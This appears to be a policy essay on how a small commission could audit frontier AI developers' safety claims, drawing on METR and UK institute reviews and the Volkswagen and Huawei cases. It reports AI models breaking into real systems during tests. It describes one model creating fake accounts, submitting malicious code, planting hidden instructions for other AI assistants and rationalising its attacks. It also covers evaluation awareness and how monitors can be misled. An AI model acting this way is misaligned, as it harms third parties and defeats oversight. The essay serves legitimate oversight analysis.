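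Reviewers with better access seem to have faced heavier redaction. The Opus 4 reviewers saw a report and some supporting files, little of which was sensitive enough to remove. The November team saw computing and staffing figures and test scores for unreleased models, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

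The terms of review also varied a lot within a few months. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days with the model before release and relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR (2026) signed off on it. In October three METR staff reviewed the part of the August risk report that dealt with misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had seen only the internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording and improved one part of their method after its comments.

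Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was starting to give a METR team employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it aimed to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and the evaluators' understanding.

### The incident Anthropic missed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Rep. Casar asked about this review in his letter, including whether these three incidents were the only ones.

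In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a batch that an earlier scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, a break-in from January involving an early version of Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the break-in when METR wrote its reviews of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, but it might not have done so if it hadn't had to prepare records for someone else to read.

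### The first government tests

The UK institute began testing frontier models in 2023. In May 2024 it published results for five models from major developers. Basic jailbreaks got past the safeguards of all five, and some models gave harmful answers even without a jailbreak. Several also answered expert-level questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. The findings were serious, but a hospital manager couldn't have used them to choose between models because the institute didn't name the ones it tested.

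The UK AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and published the results about a month later. The American team tried jailbreaks that were already public, and most of them worked. So a small government team found a developer's safeguards weak and reported this publicly, but only after the model was on sale.

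The American center published its harshest results about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cooperation it didn't need because anyone can download its models. In September 2025 the center reported that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The US Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American superiority. They may well have been accurate, but an outsider would want to know whether the center could have published a similar result about an American company, particularly now that it has stopped publishing assessments.

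### An attack on a real software project

On 28 July 2026 the UK institute's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been giving models a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It reviewed 122 runs and found that a model had acted against real people or organisations in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

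In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute was partly to blame. It had deliberately connected the exercise to the internet, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to see what the models could do. Outside evaluators who test for dangerous abilities can create hazards, so an Indian commission that ran such tests would need its own security engineers.

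The institute then investigated why Mythos 5 had done it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation without internet access. On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue while another program faked the internet's responses. Separately, they asked it whether attacking would be wrong.

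After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said it would do harm. These included Mythos 5.1, whose safety claims Anthropic had published in September.

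Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad arguments. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 invalid arguments of this kind, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They think this is like motivated reasoning in people, who find reasons to believe whatever lets them carry on.

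Analysing an earlier incident of its own, Anthropic had found that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable. METR's researcher had shown that monitors work much better when they can read a model's plans, but a monitor misled by the model's excuses could still miss the problem.

Six researchers at the institute did this work in under three months. They had Mythos 5's full chain of thought and the complete, unredacted transcripts, which only a small number of people at each organisation could see. They discussed their findings with Anthropic throughout, and each side published its own analysis. They are also passing the transcripts to METR for an independent review. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", but it had published its August risk report before reviewing these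 transcripts, so the institute's test produced evidence that the company's own argument had not taken into account.

### Evaluation awareness

The investigators also encountered evaluation awareness, which weakens almost every behavioural test because a model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations that it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave only 2% of the time, and will underestimate the real problem by a factor of five. In general, if the model recognises a share *r* of tests, and misbehaves at rate *p* when it thinks the situation is real and at rate *q* when it thinks it is a test, evaluators will observe a rate of

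(1 − *r*)*p* + *rq*

They want to know *p*, but they measure only the total.

A simulated test can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model behaves worse toward simulated people than real ones and *q* is therefore higher than *p*. Mythos 5 attacked a real person partly because its reasoning had treated him as part of a simulation. A developer could use this possibility to excuse any bad result. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators reject the excuse and treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, because some models also claim to be in a simulation during real use, and because Mythos 5 was wrong about the maintainer it attacked.

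Newer models make the problem worse. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment with the edited summaries because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trusted. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the researchers thought that part of the improvement might come from the model suspecting that it was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether better training or evaluation awareness explained the newer models' good behaviour. They had run similar experiments on the same models, so more skill at the institute would probably not have settled the disagreement.

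Developers' own tests are also vulnerable to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. METR told Anthropic in 2025 that this might be affecting its tests of Opus 4 more than Anthropic claimed, and made the same criticism about Opus 4.6. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its own argument.

Evaluators can read a model's chain of thought for signs that it recognises a test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using another AI to read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. METR raised this among its criticisms of the Opus 4 report.

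The developer has one advantage over outside evaluators because it can see how its model behaves in ordinary work. The model is less likely to change its behavior to look good there than in a test, and an outsider who can only send it questions is always running a test. This is a strong reason to give evaluators samples of real logs, and METR's agreements with Anthropic have been moving in that direction.

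### What the teams confirmed and what they could not reach

| Claim or question | What the outside team concluded | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 poses a very low sabotage risk | Agreed, after the company corrected an answer about training | Whether the computing estimates and most checklist answers were right |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | Agreed, but on other evidence, because the company's own was inadequate | Whether the company should have kept its other evidence private |
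| Can agents inside four companies escape control? | Small rogue deployments were plausible, but not robust ones | What the companies chose not to share |
| AI has not yet doubled Anthropic's pace of research | The company had plausibly crossed its threshold | Which side of the line it was on |
| Newer Claude models behave better than Mythos 5 | They attacked less often | Whether they would also behave better when they did not suspect a test |

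Small teams were best at evaluating claims supported by an argument they could read. They could spot a badly designed survey or a missing step without repeating Anthropic's research. They also did well when they could ask a precise question and the company had to look for the answer. They were much less successful at checking numbers that only the company could produce, such as the amount of computing used to develop a model. They were also much less successful with claims about a model's goals, which Anthropic itself was not much better able to evaluate.

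None of these reviews covered the claim that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a weapons specialist. METR's reviews deal with sabotage, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic works with SecureBio, a biological risk nonprofit, but a commission checking the weapons claim would have much less published work to build on.

### How much the voluntary reviews prove

A defender of small commissions would point out how few people these reviews took. The equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks produced a better estimate of Anthropic's pace than the company had published. Six researchers showed that a model would attack people it had just said it would be wrong to attack. Both groups did something the developer had not done in public, so they were not simply repeating its claims. This is strong evidence against the premise that judging a safety claim takes nearly as much skill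 and information as producing it.

There is weaker evidence that reviewers are right when they approve a claim. METR agreed that Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe, and no catastrophe followed. But a careless reviewer could have approved most models so far with the same result.

A sceptic would reply that the companies decided what the reviewers saw, when they saw it and how much of it they could publish. METR admitted that it sometimes held back unflattering claims, partly to protect relationships it needed. A reader of METR's four-company study commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." None of the reviewers could delay a release, and the November assessment covered models that Anthropic's staff had been using for months.

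The sceptic is right about this, but the problem comes from the terms of access, not the size of the team. METR would have faced the same redactions with 300 staff, and the much larger UK institute also depends on permission. The stronger objection is that most of the detailed findings concern Anthropic, probably because it let reviewers see more than its competitors did and not because its models are worse. The findings show what a small team can find at a developer that answers follow-up questions and rechecks its answers. A developer with something to hide could have refused the interviews or the entire review.

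## How a small commission can check a large developer

Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software to beat the official emissions test, and American regulators approved the cars for years without noticing. Five researchers at West Virginia University found that the cars polluted more on the road than in the test, and they didn't need the company's permission to do so. Their work is good evidence against the sceptics' premise that judging a claim takes nearly as much skill and information as producing it. A small team had less success in Britain's attempt to check the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which is probably closer to what an AI commission would face.

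### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. It assumed that diesels sold in the United States were clean, because American limits were the strictest in the world, and looked for someone to measure their emissions on the road. West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and got $69,387, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

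The team couldn't find diesel cars to rent on the East Coast, so it went to California and borrowed a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The researchers fitted each car with portable measuring equipment, which cost about $250,000, and drove it through cities, along highways and up into the hills. They also put the two Volkswagens through the official test on rollers at a state laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these levels of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog:

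| Car | Official laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except in the hills (about 10 times) |

Regulators had tested such cars only in the laboratory. In WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016), Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, compared this to giving a student all the questions before the exam. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) picked only a few dozen cars a year for its own checks, which had found nothing wrong.

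The road results did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The BMW also went far over the limit in the hills, and the researchers confined their conclusions to the three cars. It took regulators with legal powers to find the explanation. Volkswagen recalled cars in December 2014, supposedly to fix the problem, but California's regulators tested repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. They and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained why. On 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to using the software.

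The EPA publicly accused the company two weeks later. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, cars going back to the 2009 model year had emissions of up to 40 times the limit. A week after the accusation, the agency announced that it would screen for such software in future.

The work cost more than the $69,387, because the university had already spent years helping to develop portable equipment for trucks. That effort followed the 1990s, when regulators caught truck-engine makers using similar software and made them fund research into pollution on the road. Luck also helped. Carder thinks the outcome might have been different if the team had found cars in the east. More than two years passed between the road tests and Volkswagen's confession, and an AI developer would have replaced its model several times by then.

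### Britain's Huawei centre

Huawei, which makes equipment that carries phone and internet traffic, had over 150,000 employees in 2013, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the British parliamentarians on the Intelligence and Security Committee. In 2010 the company had opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine its products for security flaws on Britain's behalf. The committee found that Huawei both funded and staffed the centre, The Independent reported, and recommended that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, staff it instead.

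The government left the centre in Huawei's ownership but set up a board to oversee it in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, chairs the board, and a Huawei executive is deputy chair. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes the other protections. Staff need the same security clearance as intelligence officers, GCHQ leads the appointment of the centre's managers, and its cyber experts decide which products to examine. The government also pays the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year that Huawei's headquarters isn't interfering.

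These protections mostly held. In 2020, however, Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre had requested, and a contractual problem limited the government's choice of products. The board accepted that the late deliveries had done no harm, but insisted that nothing should limit the government's choice.

The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). Six people resigned in 2019, but recruitment brought the number to 39. That year the staff evaluated 42 products and four larger network installations, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). They could not have done this without software that scanned all of Huawei's code.

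The board's confidence fell as the centre learned more. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) found that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". For 2017–18 the board could give "only limited assurance" of this, and it said the same in its next two reports. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them, but the fixes introduced another major fault, and the government's experts made it rewrite the code.

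Huawei also supplied five versions of one 5G base station to four British operators, so the centre had to analyse each version separately. It had to check that the networks were running the same code Huawei had shown it. By the end of 2019 it had confirmed this for eight product builds.

The 2021 report dropped the phrase "limited assurance" but found no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering. The government had already decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions, which forced Huawei to change its components and made its equipment harder to vouch for. It's unclear whether Britain would have acted on the centre's findings alone.

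The board's 2019 report did not certify that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors (secret ways in), though Huawei (2019) announced that the report had shown this. The government's experts did say they did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but the board's main complaint was that the code was bad enough for other attackers to exploit.

### Why Volkswagen got a clear answer

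The West Virginia team could measure a car's emissions and compare them with a legal limit. The same car passed in the laboratory and failed on the road, so Volkswagen could not blame a different version. The British board had to judge whether all the risks from Huawei's equipment could be managed in the long term, across many products that kept changing. The number of faults found could not answer that question, even if it had been zero.

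The West Virginia team could not have certified Volkswagen's diesels as clean after driving two of them. But the Huawei centre could answer narrow questions clearly, such as whether the code in a particular product was safe enough to keep.

The sceptics' premise is therefore wrong about finding faults, which can take far less skill and information than making the product. It is closer to the truth about approving a product. About 39 expert staff with access to Huawei's source code could not vouch for the company after a decade, though partly because its engineering did not merit approval. The two cases also make small teams look more effective than they are, because researchers who test a cheating car and notice nothing go unreported.

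Anthropic's claim that its model cannot stand in for a weapons specialist is more like the Huawei question, since it covers every way of prompting the model. A commission can make it more like the Volkswagen question by pre-registering a result that would refute it. Passing would not prove the model safe, but the commission could then give clear rejections and approvals that state their limits.

### Who has to prove what

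The British board's verdict of "limited assurance" could not force anyone to stop using Huawei's equipment. If the law had required Huawei to prove its equipment safe before selling it, the same verdict would have stopped sales.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed an American law that would put the burden on the evaluator by requiring a government centre to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the centre could not block a model, and that the developer could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. The check would therefore depend on the centre's staff keeping up, and a developer could make release more likely by sending them 10,000 disorganised pages.

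If the law instead kept the model off the market until the commission accepted a safety case, the developer would have a reason to keep the document short and clear. The commission could send back a claim like "the risk is very low" as too vague to assess.

The drawback is delay. Sexton, who supports compulsory vetting, notes that frontier models ship every few months while agencies such as the US drug regulator can take years. The commission should have a deadline too, but it should be paused while the commission waits for the developer to answer. If the commission missed its deadline through its own fault, the developer could release the model with extra safeguards.

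### Rerunning the decisive test

A commission can catch a developer that misreports its tests without repeating all of them. Brundage and colleagues include rerunning a sample of the company's tests in their second level of audit, to confirm that the company ran them as it described. They also suggest building a statistical signature of the audited model, so that the auditor can tell whether the public is getting the same one. This is similar to checking that Huawei's code matched its equipment.

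The commission should rerun the test that would change its verdict if the result were different. For the weapons claim, that is the exercise with the unguarded model, even if the developer has passed many easier tests. The commission should also vary the test, for instance by changing the pathogen or giving the testers more time, because a developer may have tuned its model to the original version. The West Virginia team learned more by testing cars on the road than it would have by repeating the laboratory tests.

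### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees may know facts that never reach a regulator's files. Boeing staff knew that a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a software fault, and a whistleblower prompted the inquiry into India's National Stock Exchange. AI developers' employees sometimes speak up as well. Leicht says that employees have disavowed their companies' answers to lawmakers soon after the companies gave them.

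A commission would need a confidential way to receive such reports and the power to punish retaliation. It could also pay whistleblowers a share of any resulting fine, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. But Indian law cannot easily protect an engineer in San Francisco. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities, but it does not cover reports to foreign regulators. India has also been slow to protect whistleblowers at home. A 2014 law covering complaints about public servants had still not come into force a decade later.

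Tips can be wrong or malicious, so the commission should treat a tip as a reason to investigate, not as a finding. Even a wrong tip is useful if it leads staff to request a record they didn't know existed.

Companies could also have a duty to report incidents. Under the American FRONTIER Act, private auditors would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, according to Sexton. India already requires companies to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. Defining an incident is harder. Khan notes that a 2022 American law on cyberattacks still has no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. An AI commission should start with a short list of examples, such as a model reaching a real system during a test, and add to it as new kinds of accidents happen.

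### AI tools and who makes them

An AI commission would rely on tools even more than the Huawei centre did, because a developer has too many logs for people to read. Anthropic used a simple filter and then Claude to search 481 million transcripts for break-ins. A commission could do something similar on a smaller scale. It could also use AI to compare a system card with the underlying records, or to write variations on a test.

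The best tools for this come from the companies under review. That creates several problems:

- A developer could cut off access, or see from the commission's queries what it was investigating.
- A government could cut it off too. The American directive of June 2026 suspended Fable 5 worldwide, so a commission that depended on it would have had to stop work. American sanctions delayed some of the Huawei centre's tools in the same way.
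- A model may share the blind spots of the model it is checking, especially if the same company trained both. The Mythos 5 investigation showed that bad arguments from one model can persuade another.

The commission could use models from at least two rival developers and, for sensitive work, run a publicly downloadable model on its own computers. The downloadable model would be weaker, but nobody could cut off the commission's access to it. Staff should also test whether each model finds faults they have planted, as they would test an outside assessor.

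### What ten random checks would catch

Suppose a developer's file contains 60 separate claims and the commission has time to check ten properly. If six of the 60 are false and the commission picks ten at random, the chance that it misses all six is

54/60 × 53/59 × … × 45/51 ≈ 0.32

so it has about a 68% chance of catching at least one. That is a good result for a sixth of the work, and a developer that is careless throughout will probably not get away with it.

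A careful developer might make 60 claims and lie in only one, the claim that decides whether it can release the model. Checking ten of the claims at random would then find the lie about 17% of the time.

| Claims checked at random, out of 60 | Chance of catching at least one of six false claims | Chance of catching a single false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 8% |
| 10 | 68% | 17% |
| 20 | 92% | 33% |
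| 30 | 99% | 50% |

These figures assume that a check always exposes a false claim. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching the single lie with ten checks falls to about 8%.

Choosing which claims to check improves the odds at much lower cost than hiring more staff. Suppose the staff shortlist the 12 claims that would change the verdict if false, and check ten of them. If the lie is on the shortlist, they have an 83% chance of finding it. Even if the shortlist omits the lie one time in four, the overall chance of finding it is still about 62%. To do as well by picking claims at random, the commission would have to check more than 37.

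The commission should still check a couple of claims at random. If it never looks beyond the shortlist, a developer that can guess the list can safely lie about anything else. With eight checks from the shortlist and two from the other 48 claims, the overall chance of catching a false claim falls to about 51%, but any claim might be checked. Choosing a good shortlist also takes experience, like that of the Gujarat inspectors who knew which factories were dirtiest, so a new commission's first shortlists would probably be poor.

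### How large a penalty has to be

A developer that cares only about money will lie if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in six, the penalty has to be more than six times the gain to deter the lie. Suppose a false claim lets a company release a model three months early and earn an extra $100 million. A $100 million fine would cost the company only about $17 million on average, so the fine would have to exceed $600 million.

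Existing penalties vary a lot by this standard. California's frontier AI law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which at one-in-six odds deters only lies worth less than about $167,000. The EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, including for giving regulators misleading information. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, enough at the same odds to deter a lie worth up to $250 million.

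Volkswagen's history suggests that small fines don't deter violations. Carder and colleagues note that it paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle an American case about devices that defeated emissions controls. In 2005 it paid $1.1 million for failing to promptly report and correct a faulty sensor. The diesel scandal has cost it more than $30 billion. Volkswagen presumably thought it was very unlikely to be caught, and until 2013 that was probably true.

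The commission also has to prove the lie. If it wins only half of its cases, the penalty must be 12 times the gain to deter lying, and courts may refuse to impose a fine that large. Better detection allows a much smaller penalty. A decent shortlist gives a 62% chance of detection, so a penalty of about 1.6 times the gain is enough if the commission can prove every case.

The law should treat mistakes more gently than lies. Anthropic gave METR a wrong answer about how it had trained Opus 4, then checked again and corrected the answer. If the company had faced a ruinous fine for the first answer, its staff might not have checked again. Heavy penalties should apply to people who knew that a statement was false, or who found out later and didn't correct it.

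### A commission with 35 technical staff

A hypothetical commission illustrates how much a small staff could do with these methods. It has nine members, who make the decisions, and 35 technical staff. It must evaluate 20 releases a year, four from each of five frontier developers. After holidays, illness and training, each of the technical staff works about 1,600 hours a year. Together they have about 56,000 hours, or 2,800 per release, enough for 14 people to work full-time for five weeks.

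At the $350,000 per specialist that IFP assumed for the American center, the 35 would cost about $12 million a year, before computing power and support staff. They could spend the 2,800 hours like this:

| Task | Hours | Claims checked | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file and choose the claims | 300 | – | Anything the developer left out that nobody thinks to ask about |
| Capability claims | 900 | 3 of 20 | Most subjects, and cleverer ways of prompting the model |
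| Safeguard claims | 500 | 2 of 15 | Most languages, and attacks that people invent after release |
| Behaviour claims | 600 | 2 of 15 | Logs outside the sample, and conduct the model hides in tests |
| Company practices | 300 | 3 of 10 | Teams and periods that the reviewers did not ask about |
| Hear the developer and write the reasons | 200 | – | – |

The commission checks ten claims and leaves 50 unchecked. Its 2,800 hours for each release are generous by the standards of the Huawei centre, whose 39 staff had under 1,400 hours for each evaluation in 2019 if they worked the same hours as the commission's staff. But deep investigations of AI models take many hours. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace took about 1,100, and the British institute's study of why Mythos 5 attacked a software project could have taken nearly 2,900. An investigation as long as the British one would leave no time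 for the weapons claim.

The hours also aren't interchangeable, since a machine-learning engineer with a free week could not mark a biology exercise. If three of the 35 are biologists, they have 240 hours between them for each release, or six weeks of one person's time. They could design a weapons exercise and mark the answers, but they would have to hire the participants. Repeating a task with 57 participants, at a day each, would take another 456 hours from outsiders.

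Releases also won't arrive evenly. If four developers submitted models on the same day, the 35 staff would need eight weeks to spend the full 2,800 hours on each. Under a 30-day limit they would have to cut each review roughly in half, and under OpenAI's proposal the developers could then release the models anyway.

### More releases or less access

Reading the file and writing the reasons takes 500 hours however many claims the commission checks. Each check takes about 230 hours on average, so the number of releases matters a great deal:

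| Releases a year | Hours per release | Claims checked, out of 60 | Chance that random checks catch a single false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11,200 | 46 | 77% |
| 10 | 5,600 | 22 | 37% |
| 20 | 2,800 | 10 | 17% |
| 40 | 1,400 | 4 | 7% |

The commission could plausibly face forty releases if it also has to review models that companies use only internally. Four checks per release wouldn't be enough even to examine one claim of each kind and rerun the decisive test properly.

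The commission could spend less time on small updates. If 12 of the 20 releases were updates that needed a third as much work as a major model, each of the eight major models would get about 4,700 hours and each update about 1,600. The commission, not the developer, would have to decide which releases counted as updates. AI tools might also save time. If they halved the hours spent on behaviour and company practices, they would free 450 hours per release, enough for about two more checks.

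The allocation above assumes that the commission can use the model without its safeguards, demand files and question staff. With only the public model and the system card, it could check little beyond the safeguards, even if it hired another 35 people.

Better access need not cost much more. If the commission posted two people permanently at each of the five developers, they would supply 16,000 hours a year, close to the 18,000 it already plans to spend on behaviour and company practices. The other 25 staff could do nearly all the remaining work from India. The ten posted staff would see unreleased models and could ask about a problem on the day it happened, though the commission would need to rotate them.

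An American developer might refuse to open its files to the commission. The commission would then have to place the burden of proof on the developer and reject any claim whose evidence it could not see. This would be awkward if every other country had already approved the model, and Indian companies would complain loudly about losing access to it. But the commission could explain its decision in a sentence, and the developer could reverse it by providing the evidence.
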